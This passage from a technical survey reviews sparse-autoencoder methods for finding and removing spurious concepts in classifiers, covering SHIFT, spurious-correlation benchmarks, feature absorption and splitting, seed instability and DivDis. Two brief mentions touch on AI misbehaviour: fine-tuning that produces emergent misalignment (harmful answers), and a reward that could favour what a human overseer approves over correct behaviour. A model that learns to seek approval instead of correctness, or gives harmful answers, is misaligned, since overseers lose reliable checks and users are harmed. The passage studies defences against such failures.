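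Even an exact indirect effect can be small for a concept that the classifier relies on, because it measures each latent while all the others stay active. Suppose the classifier gives both latents a weight of 3. Removing both raises the loss by 0.69, but removing only one raises it by 0.046, since the other is enough to identify the photograph. With the cut-off of 0.1 that Marks and colleagues used in their main test of SHIFT, neither latent would appear on the list. Ambiguous data make this more likely, because two completely correlated concepts can replace each other on every source example.

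### From the ranking to a repaired classifier

For a text classifier, SHIFT adds up each latent's effect over all the tokens in a text, averages the totals over the source examples, and keeps the latents above the cut-off. A person then inspects each remaining latent by looking at passages from a general text collection that activate it strongly, and at the words whose predicted probability changes most when it is set to zero. This step uses additional unlabelled text, but no additional labels and no further examples from the classification task.

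The person decides whether each latent is relevant to the intended task, and the program ablates the irrelevant ones by fixing them at zero. Ablation can also damage the classifier's use of the intended concept, so an optional last step retrains the classifier on the same source data with the ablated latents still at zero.

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labelled by occupation and gender. The source data contained only male professors, labelled 0, and female nurses, labelled 1, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The classifier was a logistic regression on activations from Pythia-70M, a small language model. The test data contained equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

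The ranking returned 67 latents, of which the researchers judged 55 irrelevant and kept 12. Many of the 67 detected gendered pronouns or names. The researchers removed one that responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made the language model more likely to produce words such as "husband" and "née". They kept one that responded to "nurse" and "RN", the abbreviation for registered nurse.

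The table gives percentage accuracy on the balanced test data. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50 means gender no longer influenced the answers overall. The last column gives the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
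| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Ablating 55 neurons chosen with test labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Ablating 55 latents chosen with test labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

For male professors and female nurses, the combinations seen in training, an answer that matches the profession also matches the gender. For male nurses and female professors, every answer matches exactly one of the two. The first two columns therefore imply that the original classifier was right about 99% of the time on the familiar combinations and followed gender about three times in four on the unfamiliar ones. After SHIFT, it followed profession about 85% of the time on the unfamiliar combinations, but its accuracy on the familiar ones fell to 92.5%. Retraining raised these figures to about 91% and 95%. The retrained classifier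 did about as well overall as one trained on balanced data, although it had never seen a labelled male nurse or female professor.

The other rows test whether the latents and the person's judgement were necessary. Concept bottleneck probing classifies a text by its similarity to twenty keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure", which the researchers chose themselves. It did better than the original classifier but worse than SHIFT. The researchers also tried to apply SHIFT to the model's individual neurons, but gave up because almost none were interpretable. Even when they used the test data's gender labels to choose which neurons to ablate, worst-group accuracy was only 41.5%. When they used those labels to rank latents by their effect on gender accuracy, the latents chosen this way matched the person's choices on average profession accuracy but did worse on the worst group, so the person's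 judgement improved on the ranking there.

People also rated how interpretable various latents and neurons were on a scale from 0 to 100. The thirty latents with the largest effects on the biography classifier averaged 81.5, compared with 52.8 for random latents and 36.0 for the thirty neurons with the largest effects. Marks and colleagues call the raters crowdworkers but recruited them from a Slack channel for machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety, and they acknowledge that a random sample would probably have given more variable ratings. The raters also tended to describe a latent's topic and miss its grammatical role, for instance writing "text about politics" for a latent that responded to plural nouns. This kind of mistake could matter for SHIFT, because a latent for feminine pronouns may fire in many passages about nursing, and a person who described it as "nursing" would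 keep it.

The experiment is strong evidence that a person can repair a classifier without labels that separate the concepts, but weaker evidence that the person can discover an unknown alternative. The researchers had created the correlation between gender and occupation themselves, so they knew what to look for, and pronouns are easy to recognise. Marks and colleagues hope to apply the method where a reward fits both good behaviour and a human overseer's approval, a situation similar to that of the engineer who labels code as correct. They did not test such a case, and latents for "a reviewer would approve this" may be much harder to tell apart from latents for "this is correct".

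### How the list changes with the model

The same labels can produce different attribution lists. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) trained classifiers on biographies in which gender again predicted occupation perfectly, using Pythia-70M and a larger language model, Gemma-2-2B. The table shows the percentage of each classifier's answers that matched profession, and the percentage that matched gender, on balanced data.

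| Model | Occupations | Profession | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Professor and nurse | 72 | 77 |
| Pythia-70M | Architect and journalist | 63 | 86 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Professor and nurse | 86 | 64 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Architect and journalist | 80 | 69 |

The classifiers on Pythia-70M relied more on gender, and those on Gemma-2-2B relied more on profession. The preference also depended on the training settings. With a large batch size (many examples per update), the Gemma-2-2B classifier's answers matched gender less than 55% of the time. Smaller batches produced a more even mixture of the two concepts, and with a high learning rate the preference varied in both direction and strength.

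A person who applied SHIFT to the large-batch classifier might find few gender latents and conclude that gender was not a problem. This could be correct for that classifier, but the labels would still fit gender perfectly, and a classifier later trained on them with a smaller model could rely mostly on gender. An attribution list therefore describes only one training run. Learning about the labels themselves would require repeating the analysis across several models and settings, or going back to selecting latents by how well they predict the labels.

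### Removing concepts during training

SHIFT edits a classifier that already relies on an unwanted concept. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (Casademunt, Juang et al., 2025) proposes a method that removes the concept while the model is still learning. Candidate concepts come from an SAE or from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. A person interprets these directions and chooses the unwanted ones. During fine-tuning, the method removes the part of the model's activations that lies along the chosen directions. It doesn't change the training data or need data from the setting where the model will be used.

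One of the method's three test tasks was emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, begins to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The method reduced these answers about tenfold without lowering performance on the training data. As with SHIFT, the result depends on a person finding the unwanted concept among the candidates. If neither the SAE nor the principal components represent that concept separately, the model can still learn it.

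Ablation also suggests a way to make an attribution list longer. If someone removes the grass latents from the photograph classifier and retrains it on the same labels, the classifier has to use another concept that fits them, perhaps "cow". A second round of attribution would list the cow latents. One could repeat this until no remaining concept fits the labels. Marks and colleagues retrained only once, to improve the classifier, so their experiment does not show how many distinct concepts this procedure would find.

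### The Spurious Correlation Removal score

SHIFT needs a person to read dozens of latents, which makes it too slow for comparing hundreds of SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues automated it in their 2024 study. Their classifier is linear and reads the SAE's output directly, so they could use a simpler attribution score:

I(a) = (d · P) × (ā₁ − ā₀).

Here d is the direction that the latent a adds to the model's activations, P is the vector of the classifier's weights, and ā₁ and ā₀ are the latent's average activations on the two classes. The first factor measures how strongly the classifier responds when the latent is active. The second is the difference in means that Kantamneni and colleagues used to find predictive latents. Even a latent that predicts the labels perfectly scores zero if the classifier does not respond to its direction.

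A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then replaced the person. For each latent, it was given five passages that activated the latent and five words that the latent made more likely, and it rated the latent's relation to each concept from 0 to 4. The program ablated the high-scoring latents that the language model rated as unrelated to the intended concept. The model's ratings agreed only moderately with a person's. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. The language model often failed to identify latents that were related to a concept.

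The study also tried a faster version that skips the reading altogether. A second classifier learns to predict the unwanted concept from labels for it, and the program ablates the latents with the highest attribution scores for this second classifier. Both versions measure the result as

S = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base).

A_base is the original classifier's accuracy on the intended concept, A_abl is its accuracy after ablation, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. With the profession accuracies from the experiment by Marks and colleagues, SHIFT scores (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86.

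*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses the faster version, which it calls Spurious Correlation Removal, as one of eight measures of SAE quality. The unwanted concept is gender for four pairs of occupations and the reviewer's sentiment for four pairs of Amazon product categories. The benchmark ablates between 5 and 500 latents, and its main comparison uses 20, few enough for a person to realistically inspect.

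Most SAE designs did worse on this score as their dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, even though larger dictionaries reconstructed activations more accurately. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a large dictionary splits a concept into many narrow latents, so removing twenty of them leaves much of the concept in place. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow concepts at the same time, did best on Gemma-2-2B and generally improved with size. They did not show this advantage on the smaller Pythia-160M. If large dictionaries do split concepts this way, a list of candidates drawn from them will also contain more duplicates.

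The score tests whether a small set of latents contains all of the unwanted concept, and whether removing them leaves the intended concept intact. Both properties are useful for a list of candidates, since "gender" and "profession" can't appear as separate entries if every relevant latent mixes the two. Like the probing and steering benchmarks, the score does not test discovery, because the experimenter supplies the unwanted concept. If a third concept in the biographies also fitted the occupation labels, such as the length of the text, the procedure would not search for it. An SAE could also score well while its user overlooked the gender latents among thousands of others.

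The test cases also avoid the main weakness of attribution. In the 2024 study, Karvonen and colleagues selected pairs of classes for which the original classifier reached at least 60% accuracy on both concepts. This made sense because ablating a concept that a classifier hardly uses can't reveal differences between SAEs. But attribution is also most likely to find both concepts in these cases. A test of coverage would have to include classifiers that don't use one of the concepts.

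The Gemma-2-2B classifiers relied more on profession than gender, so the study treated profession as the unwanted concept for them and gender as the intended one. For professors and nurses, the best ablation raised gender accuracy from 64% to 83% and lowered profession accuracy from 86% to 65%. The method can move a classifier toward either concept, so a person has to decide which one the labels were meant to represent.

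### Removing known cues from an image model

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, tried a similar approach on images. CLIP is a model that matches images with text, so it can classify a photograph by comparing it with sentences such as "A photo of a tabby cat". The researchers trained SAEs with 49,152 latents on each layer of CLIP's image network and tested whether ablating latents could reduce CLIP's reliance on misleading cues.

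One task was to classify celebrities' gender in the CelebA dataset, with blond hair as the misleading cue. Another, Waterbirds, was to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds against backgrounds of either water or land. The researchers split the training images by the cue, for example into blond and not blond. They selected every latent whose average activation was higher on the first group by more than a threshold, and chose the threshold that worked best on validation data.

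| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy before | After ablating latents | After, allowing losses in other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 77.8 | 81.1 | 86.7 |
| Waterbirds | 22.4 | 24.6 | 36.6 |

For the last column, the researchers let accuracy on the other groups fall by up to 4%. The figures are for the best layer and SAE for each task. Under the stricter rule, the best layers were the middle ones for CelebA and an early one for Waterbirds, and ablation in about half of the layers did not change worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Ablating neurons selected in the same way helped even less. The best result was 78.9% on CelebA, and Waterbirds did not improve.

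The Waterbirds result is much weaker than the one for professors and nurses. Under the stricter rule, CLIP still misclassified about three quarters of the birds in its worst group. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. A background covers much of an image and may involve many latents, while much of the information about gender in a biography is in a few pronouns. CLIP also never trained on the Waterbirds labels in this experiment, so its errors reflect associations from its original training. Joseph and colleagues also selected latents that detected the background without first measuring which ones influenced CLIP's answers.

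The method worked better against typographic attacks, in which someone writes a misleading word on an image. CLIP may classify a photograph of another object as a tiger if the word "tiger" appears on it. This resembles Armstrong's example of faces with "happy" or "sad" printed on them. To find the relevant latents, Joseph and colleagues compared ordinary photographs with copies that had words added. They ablated 495 latents, about 1% of the dictionary. On three sets of attacked images, accuracy rose from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by only 0.7 percentage points.

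In all three tasks, the researchers knew the cue and had images with and without it. The results are therefore about removing a known cue, like the Spurious Correlation Removal score. They also show that removal can fail even when the concept is easy to name. A person who rejects "water background" from a list may still have a classifier that depends heavily on the background.

### Browsing a text classifier's latents

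A person who doesn't know the misleading cue needs a way to explore the dictionary. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, built a visual tool for this called SAEfarer. It relates latents to a classifier's predictions and errors, rather than to the labels in a dataset as HypotheSAEs does.

For each latent, the tool collects all the texts that activate it and counts how the classifier labelled them. The user chooses a predicted label and a true label, and the tool ranks the latents by the share of their texts with that combination. For example, if the classifier sorts news articles by topic, the user can look for latents that activate on technology articles misclassified as business. The user can also ignore the true label and rank latents by how often the classifier predicts "sports" when they activate.

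Five doctoral students who worked on interpretability explored the news classifier for thirty minutes each. They generally found the rankings helpful and gave the tool an average usability score of 79 out of 100. Some couldn't tell whether an apparent error came from the classifier or from an incorrect label, because the tool showed only a short extract of each article. Several wanted to examine groups of latents that fire together, and some found latents they couldn't interpret. The evaluation did not measure whether the students correctly identified what the classifier relied on.

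Kerrigan and colleagues point out that their rankings show correlation and can't establish that a concept causes a prediction. This problem is worst on ambiguous source data. If the photograph classifier detects grass, it predicts "cow" on every source photograph in which the grass latent or the cow latent fires, so the two latents tie at 100%. Ranking by errors doesn't help either, because the classifier makes no errors on these photographs.

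The rankings would be more informative on target data. Suppose the target photographs are split equally among cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. A classifier that follows grass still predicts "cow" on every photograph in which the grass latent fires, but on only half of those in which the cow latent fires. This comparison needs no target labels because it uses the classifier's own predictions. It could still mislead if another concept, such as a green tint in the image, always accompanied grass in the target data. To check whether the classifier uses the grass latent itself, the user would have to ablate it and see whether the predictions change.

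## How a dictionary's list goes wrong

If no latent in the dictionary represents "cow", then "cow" will be missing from the list, whether the user looks for latents that match the labels or for latents that influence a classifier. A latent can also be too broad, covering both cows and grass, or too narrow, covering only one breed of cow. In a dictionary with tens of thousands of latents, some will match the labels by chance.

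### Missing concepts

An SAE's reconstruction x̂ never exactly equals the activation vector x. The error x − x̂ contains whatever the model represents that the dictionary lacks. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) reports this error for SAEs of different sizes trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The mean squared error fell from 2.72 with 768 latents to 1.21 with 49,152, so a dictionary 64 times as large still had 44% of the smaller one's error.

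Part of the error comes from concepts that have no latent. To find them, Leask and colleagues compared the directions of the latents in two dictionaries. Of the 1,536 latents in the larger one, 657 had no close match among the 768 in the smaller one. Adding such latents to the smaller SAE tended to reduce its error, so they carried information that it lacked. One responded to the phrase "make sure". On text that activated this latent, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other text, while the larger SAE's was only 0.29 higher.

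A user can look for the same sign by checking whether the SAE reconstructs some of the photographs much worse than the rest. Those photographs may share a concept that the dictionary lacks. The user can also train a probe on x − x̂ alone. If the probe predicts the labels, the dictionary has missed some information that fits them. The probe doesn't identify the missing concept, though, and it may only be detecting an imprecise reconstruction of a concept already on the list.

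Rare concepts are the most likely to be missing, because a latent that seldom fires does little to reduce the average training loss. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) cites an SAE from the AI company Anthropic that had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods but none for smaller places such as coffee shops. Anthropic's researchers observed that a dictionary may need a billion latents to include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

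Muhamed and colleagues propose a solution that needs fewer resources, the specialised SAE. They start with a general SAE and a few examples from the field of interest, retrieve similar passages from a large text collection, and continue training the SAE on those passages. The user has to know the field but not the missing concept. For the professor and nurse test, they used five biographies to retrieve 8 million tokens, then applied SHIFT, which ablates the latents that represent gender. Worst-group accuracy was 88.5% with the specialised SAE and 76.0% with the general one.

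Two details weaken this result. After SHIFT's optional retraining step, the figures were 89.5% and 89.0%, so the advantage almost disappeared. The experimenters also used labels from the balanced data to help select the specialised SAE's latents, and nobody read those latents. The general SAE's figures are identical to those that Marks and colleagues obtained when a person chose the latents, so the two results may differ in the selection method as well as in the SAE.

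In another experiment in the same paper, Muhamed and colleagues isolated the effect of missing latents by cutting the general dictionary from 32,768 latents to 4,096. Worst-group accuracy fell to 48.6%, and retraining the classifier raised it only to 57.1%. When they continued training the reduced dictionary on the retrieved passages, worst-group accuracy rose to 78.8% before retraining the classifier and 88.5% after.

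They also tried changing the training objective. Instead of the average loss over N examples, the SAE minimises

(1/t) log( (1/N) Σᵢ exp(t Lᵢ) ),

where Lᵢ is the loss on example i. When t is close to zero, this is the ordinary average. When t is large, it approaches the largest single loss, so the SAE has to reconstruct even its worst examples. On physics papers, this objective produced latents for more of the rare words, and a language model could predict the latents' activations better from their descriptions. In a small test model, it also slightly raised the average error.

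### Merged concepts

An SAE trained only on the source photographs may learn a single latent for cows on grass, because one active latent incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two. Suppose "cow" and "grass" add perpendicular vectors of length 1 to the activations. Two separate latents need a total activation of 2 to reconstruct a cow on grass. A single latent that points halfway between the two directions needs only √2, or about 1.41, so its sparsity penalty is about 30% lower. The merged latent reconstructs the source photographs just as well, so it gives the SAE a lower training loss.

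Broad training data remove this advantage. On a photograph with a cow but no grass, the merged latent can reproduce only half of the cow vector's squared length, and the other half is reconstruction error. With λ = 0.1, two separate latents have a lower total loss than the merged one once the data include one photograph with only a cow or only grass for every eight with both. A general image collection probably meets this condition, but the source photographs do not.

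Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a more general result. They assume that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of basic features. Under this assumption, larger SAEs recover more of the most common features, provided that each feature sometimes occurs without each of the others and the SAE allows a suitable number of active latents. They point out that no SAE could separate two features that always occur together.

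Even when an SAE is trained on a broad collection of texts, a small dictionary can combine unrelated concepts in one latent. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg trained SAEs on 90 million texts, and one latent in a dictionary of 4,096 responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. These concepts had separate latents in a dictionary of 131,072.

Large dictionaries can merge concepts in another way. Leask and colleagues give the example of three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and activate two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE can learn nine latents, one for each combination, and activate only one. Similarly, a large dictionary might have one latent for cows without grass, one for grass without cows and one for cows on grass. Only the last would fire on the source photographs, so the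 list would contain "cow on grass" but neither "cow" nor "grass", even though the SAE's training data included each alone.

The user can find the parts by looking for latents with similar directions. In the example, the combined latent has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each of the other two. Leask and colleagues automated this search with a meta-SAE, a second SAE that reconstructs the directions of the first SAE's latents. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. A language model given only the descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so its lists of parts are incomplete.

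### Split and absorbed concepts

A dictionary can also divide a concept too finely. In Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues' *A is for Absorption* (2024), one SAE had separate latents for words beginning with a capital L and a small l. This is called feature splitting, and it does little harm if the user recognises the fragments. Absorption is harder to notice. A latent appears to represent a general concept but fails to fire on certain examples, because a more specific latent fires on them instead.

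Both faults can push a concept down the list. Suppose there are 100 photographs of cows on grass (40 Holsteins, 35 Jerseys and 25 Highland cattle) and 100 photographs of camels on sand.

| How the dictionary represents "cow" | Latent | Cow photographs on which it fires | Separation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent | Cow | 100 | 1.00 |
| Split by breed | Holstein | 40 | 0.63 |
| | Jersey | 35 | 0.61 |
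| | Highland | 25 | 0.57 |
| Absorbed | Cow, except Holsteins | 60 | 0.71 |
| | Holstein | 40 | 0.63 |

If the dictionary has a single latent for grass, that latent scores 1 in every case. A short list could then include "grass" and omit "cow", although both concepts fit the labels perfectly.

Chanin and colleagues traced absorption to the sparsity penalty. They trained an SAE with four latents on artificial data built from four features. When the features occurred independently, each latent learned one of them. They then made the second feature occur only when the first was also present, as "Holstein" occurs only with "cow". The first latent stopped firing whenever the second feature was present, and the second latent's direction now included both features. The SAE could then reconstruct the data equally well using one active latent instead of two when both features were present.

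They found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B. One latent fired on most words that begin with S but not on the word "short". A latent for "short" fired instead, and its direction contained a small component of "starts with S". When they removed this component from the latent, ablating the latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. It could also undermine repairs to a classifier. If a latent for "actress" has absorbed part of the gender concept, ablating the main gender latent leaves that part in place.

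One can detect absorption by training a probe for the concept on the raw activations and looking for examples that the probe classifies correctly but the latent misses. Chanin and colleagues detect splitting by checking whether a probe that reads two latents does clearly better than one that reads a single latent. Both checks require examples in which the candidate concepts vary separately. On the source photographs, a probe that reads the Holstein and grass latents does better than one that reads only the Holstein latent, so the splitting check would treat grass as a fragment of "cow".

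Researchers disagree about whether larger dictionaries will solve the problem. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg predict that broad latents lost through splitting will return as the dictionary grows. For the prefix "a", they found a latent in a dictionary of 512 latents that fired on at least 88% of the examples for each of four longer prefixes. In a dictionary of 2,048, the corresponding latent fired on only 24% of the "ab" examples and 34% of the "ap" examples, and those two prefixes now had latents of their own. In much larger dictionaries, the broad latent recovered. The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest ones, which suggests that too strict a limit on active latents had caused it.

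Chanin and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that changing an SAE's size or sparsity would not be enough. They studied single words inside language models, while Peng, Kleinberg and Garg studied embeddings of whole texts, so each conclusion may hold in its own setting. Either way, it makes sense to search dictionaries of several sizes and sparsity levels.

### Dictionaries that change with the random seed

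Two SAEs of the same size can also learn different latents from the same data if their training starts from different random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares SAEs with 131,000 latents that were trained on part of Llama 3 8B and differed only in their seed. The dictionaries shared just 30% of their latents. SAEs that keep only the K largest activations depended more on the seed than those that use the ‖z‖₁ penalty.

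The activations can vary even when the dictionaries look alike. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore sets a stricter standard, under which an SAE is identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data would produce approximately the same dictionary and the same activations, apart from the order and sign of the latents. Separation scores depend on the activations, so a concept could have a similar latent in two dictionaries and still rank high on one list of candidates and low on the other.

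For common concepts, the problem is probably smaller than the 30% figure suggests. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in an independently trained SAE. The stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while the unstable ones mostly responded to rare surface forms. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg also found that about 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary up to 131,072. This is compatible with the 30% figure because a small dictionary contains mainly common concepts, while one of 131,000 also contains many rare ones. "Cow" and "grass" would probably appear under most seeds, but an unusual alternative might appear under only one.

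The simplest precaution is to train several SAEs and compare their lists. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) combine the dictionaries by bagging or boosting. In bagging, the SAEs differ only in their starting weights, and the combined dictionary keeps the latents of all of them. In boosting, the first SAE reconstructs the activations and each later one reconstructs the error left by the earlier ones, so boosting also helps with missing concepts. Unlike DivDis, neither method rewards its models for disagreeing.

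The table compares ensembles of eight SAEs with one large SAE that has the same total number of latents. Stability is the average similarity between a latent and its closest match in other training runs. The last column gives the Spurious Correlation Removal score, on which 1 means ablation worked as well as training on balanced data.

| | Stability (Gemma-2-2B) | Squared error (Gemma-2-2B) | Removal score, professor and nurse (Pythia-70M) |
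|---|---|---|---|
| One large SAE | 0.27 | 472 | 0.047 |
| Bagging | 0.63 | 234 | 0.021 |
| Boosting | 0.58 | 47 | 0.066 |

Ensembles were much more stable, but this hardly helped remove gender from the classifier. All the removal scores are close to zero, and the confidence intervals for boosting and the large SAE overlap. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that bagging did worst because it produced many similar gender latents, so ablating twenty of them left others active. Anyone reading such a dictionary's list would also have more duplicates to merge. Gerasimov and colleagues avoid some of this repetition by pooling only the unique latents from several seeds. In their tests, the pooled SAE was more stable and explained as much of the variance.

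Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, change how a single SAE learns. Each latent has one vector e that detects its concept in the activations and another vector d that adds the concept to the reconstruction. In ordinary SAEs, the product e · d is close to 1 for many latents but close to 0 for many others, and the latter are less likely to reappear in a second SAE. Aligned training requires the product to equal 1. It does this by learning an unrestricted vector a and setting

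e = a + ((1 − a · d) / ‖d‖²) d.

In dictionaries of 4,096 latents, this reduced the share that never fire from about 20% to almost zero. It also made dictionaries from different seeds more alike. On the Spurious Correlation Removal test, it improved the results for Pythia-160M at every sparsity level, but ordinary training did slightly better on Gemma-2-2B when few latents were active. Brzozowski and Chung tested only these two models.

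They also warn about how researchers measure stability. Another design, the archetypal SAE, seemed to produce similar dictionaries under different seeds, but they attribute this to the runs sharing an initialisation. Agreement between dictionaries is evidence of a stable latent only if the training runs started independently.

### Entries that match by chance

With few labelled examples, a large dictionary will contain latents that fit the labels by coincidence. Suppose a dictionary has 32,768 latents, each of which fires on a random half of the photographs. With ten labelled photographs, each latent has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching every label, so about 32 latents will match. With twenty photographs, the expected number is 0.03. More source data can therefore remove coincidental matches, but not a latent such as "grass" that fits the labels throughout the source data.

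Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls the number of coincidences with a statistical method called knockoffs. The program creates an artificial copy of each latent that has the same correlations with the other latents but no information of its own about the labels. It then fits a lasso to the latents and their copies together and calculates, for each latent j,

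Wⱼ = |coefficient of the latent| − |coefficient of its copy|.

An irrelevant latent is as likely to have a negative W as a positive one, so the number of large negative values gives an estimate of how many large positive values are coincidences. The program keeps latents with W ≥ τ, where τ is the smallest threshold t for which

(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W ≥ t) ≤ q.

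With q = 0.1, at most 10% of the selected latents should be false entries on average.

Enkhbayar applied this test to 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative and kept 129 of 512 latents. Those 512 had the highest average activation of the dictionary's 32,768 latents, so the test would miss most rare concepts. The guarantee is also approximate, because Enkhbayar drew the copies from a normal distribution, while latent activations are never negative and are often zero. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% of the tested latents carry no relevant signal, but a test can also reject a relevant latent because the evidence is too weak.

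The method is poorly suited to complete correlation. Like the lasso on its own, it can reject "cow" because "grass" carries the same information. The program also limits how far any copy may differ from its original, and the limit depends on how close to redundant the latents are. If two latents have identical activations, Enkhbayar's settings would make every copy almost the same as its original. For latents that fire on half of the examples, the correlation between copy and original would be about 0.98. It would then be hard for the program to select any latent, including those unrelated to the redundant pair.

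Another kind of false entry is a latent that looks meaningful but does not correspond to anything the model learned. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose latents had directions or activation patterns constrained to random values.

| | Random baselines | Trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
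| Probing with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Because the scores are similar, a readable description and good probing accuracy are weak evidence that a latent is a real part of the model, though the scores don't prove that trained latents are meaningless. A user can run the same search on a random baseline and see whether the baseline's list looks equally convincing.

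Someone using the list can still check directly whether each proposed concept fits the labels, but they have to rely on the latent itself to learn which concepts a classifier uses.

### Concepts that need several latents

A user who wants to consider combinations such as "cow or grass" usually has to build them from separate latents, and the number of combinations grows quickly. If twenty different latents match every source label, they form 190 pairs. Each pair gives an "and" function and an "or" function, which adds 380 candidates that also fit the source data perfectly.

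A large dictionary may contain some of the "and" functions as single latents, as with the blue square. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, found what seems to be an example in a classifier that sorts photographs of aircraft into 70 families. One latent responded mainly to rear landing gear, but the fifty image patches that activated it most strongly all came from Boeing 737s, so it apparently represented rear landing gear on a 737. A person who labeled it just "landing gear" would add the wrong candidate to the list.

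Sharma also tested whether the classifier depended on individual latents. The test used eight easily interpreted latents, including ones for fuselage windows and biplane struts, and the fifty patches that activated each one most strongly. Setting a latent to zero across the whole image never changed the predicted aircraft family. Blurring the area around the patch changed 22% of predictions, compared with 4.5% for a random area of the same size. The latents located important parts of the image, but none was necessary for the classifier's decision.

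The blurred area covered up to nine patches, so blurring it removed more than the latent's own concept. Blurring only the selected patch changed 1.5% of predictions, which is much closer to the result for the latents. But it reduced the classifier's margin (the gap between the scores of the correct family and the highest-scoring other family) by 0.62, while setting the latent to zero at that patch reduced the margin by only 0.007. Sharma concludes that the evidence for an aircraft's type is spread over several latents and regions, though the study covers one classifier and a small, hand-picked set of latents. To find out whether the classifier relies on landing gear, a user would have to find all the latents that respond to landing gear and suppress them together.

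## Training classifiers that agree on the labels and disagree elsewhere

An ensemble can find a concept missing from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary because it trains a new classifier for each candidate concept instead of choosing among existing features. But it needs unlabelled target data for which the candidate concepts imply different labels, such as photographs of cows on sand.

DivDis, D-BAT and ACE follow the same basic procedure. The user collects labelled source data and unlabelled target data, then chooses a network and a number of heads. At each training step, the program draws a small batch from each dataset. It computes each head's ordinary classification loss on the source batch, and a second loss that is high when the heads' answers on the target batch are too similar. It then adjusts the network's weights to reduce a weighted sum of the two losses.

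The methods differ mainly in their target loss. Rewarding disagreement alone is not enough because, as Lee and colleagues point out, a classifier and its opposite always disagree even though they rely on the same feature. For example, one head could output 1 only on the target photographs with grass, and another only on those without it.

### DivDis: statistically independent heads

DivDis trains the heads so that one head's answer on a target photograph gives no information about another's. It measures this with mutual information. For heads i and j,

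I(i, j) = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p_i(a) p_j(b)) ],

where the sum runs over every combination of an answer a from head i and an answer b from head j. The term p(a, b) is the share of target examples that receive this combination, and p_i(a) and p_j(b) are the shares that receive each answer separately. Heads actually output probabilities, so the program multiplies the two heads' probabilities on each example and averages over the batch.

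Mutual information is zero when the two heads' answers are statistically independent. If the two answers are equally common, it is 1 bit when the heads always agree and also when they always disagree. A classifier paired with its opposite therefore receives the highest possible loss.

A head could also reach zero mutual information by giving the same answer to every target photograph, since a constant answer carries no information. To discourage this, Lee and colleagues add an optional penalty on each head's label frequencies:

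R(i) = Σ p_i(a) log [ p_i(a) / q(a) ].

Here q(a) is how often the user expects answer a in the target data. A user who expects the source and target data to contain similar shares of each label can set q to the label frequencies in the source data. The same q applies to every head, so it can't match two concepts that occur at different rates.

The full DivDis objective is

Σ L(i) + λ₁ Σ I(i, j) + λ₂ Σ R(i),

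where L(i) is head i's loss on the source data, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights that the user chooses. All the heads train together and share the whole network except the last layer, so an additional head costs little. A training step takes about twice as long as usual because the network has to process two batches.

### D-BAT: maximal disagreement, one model at a time

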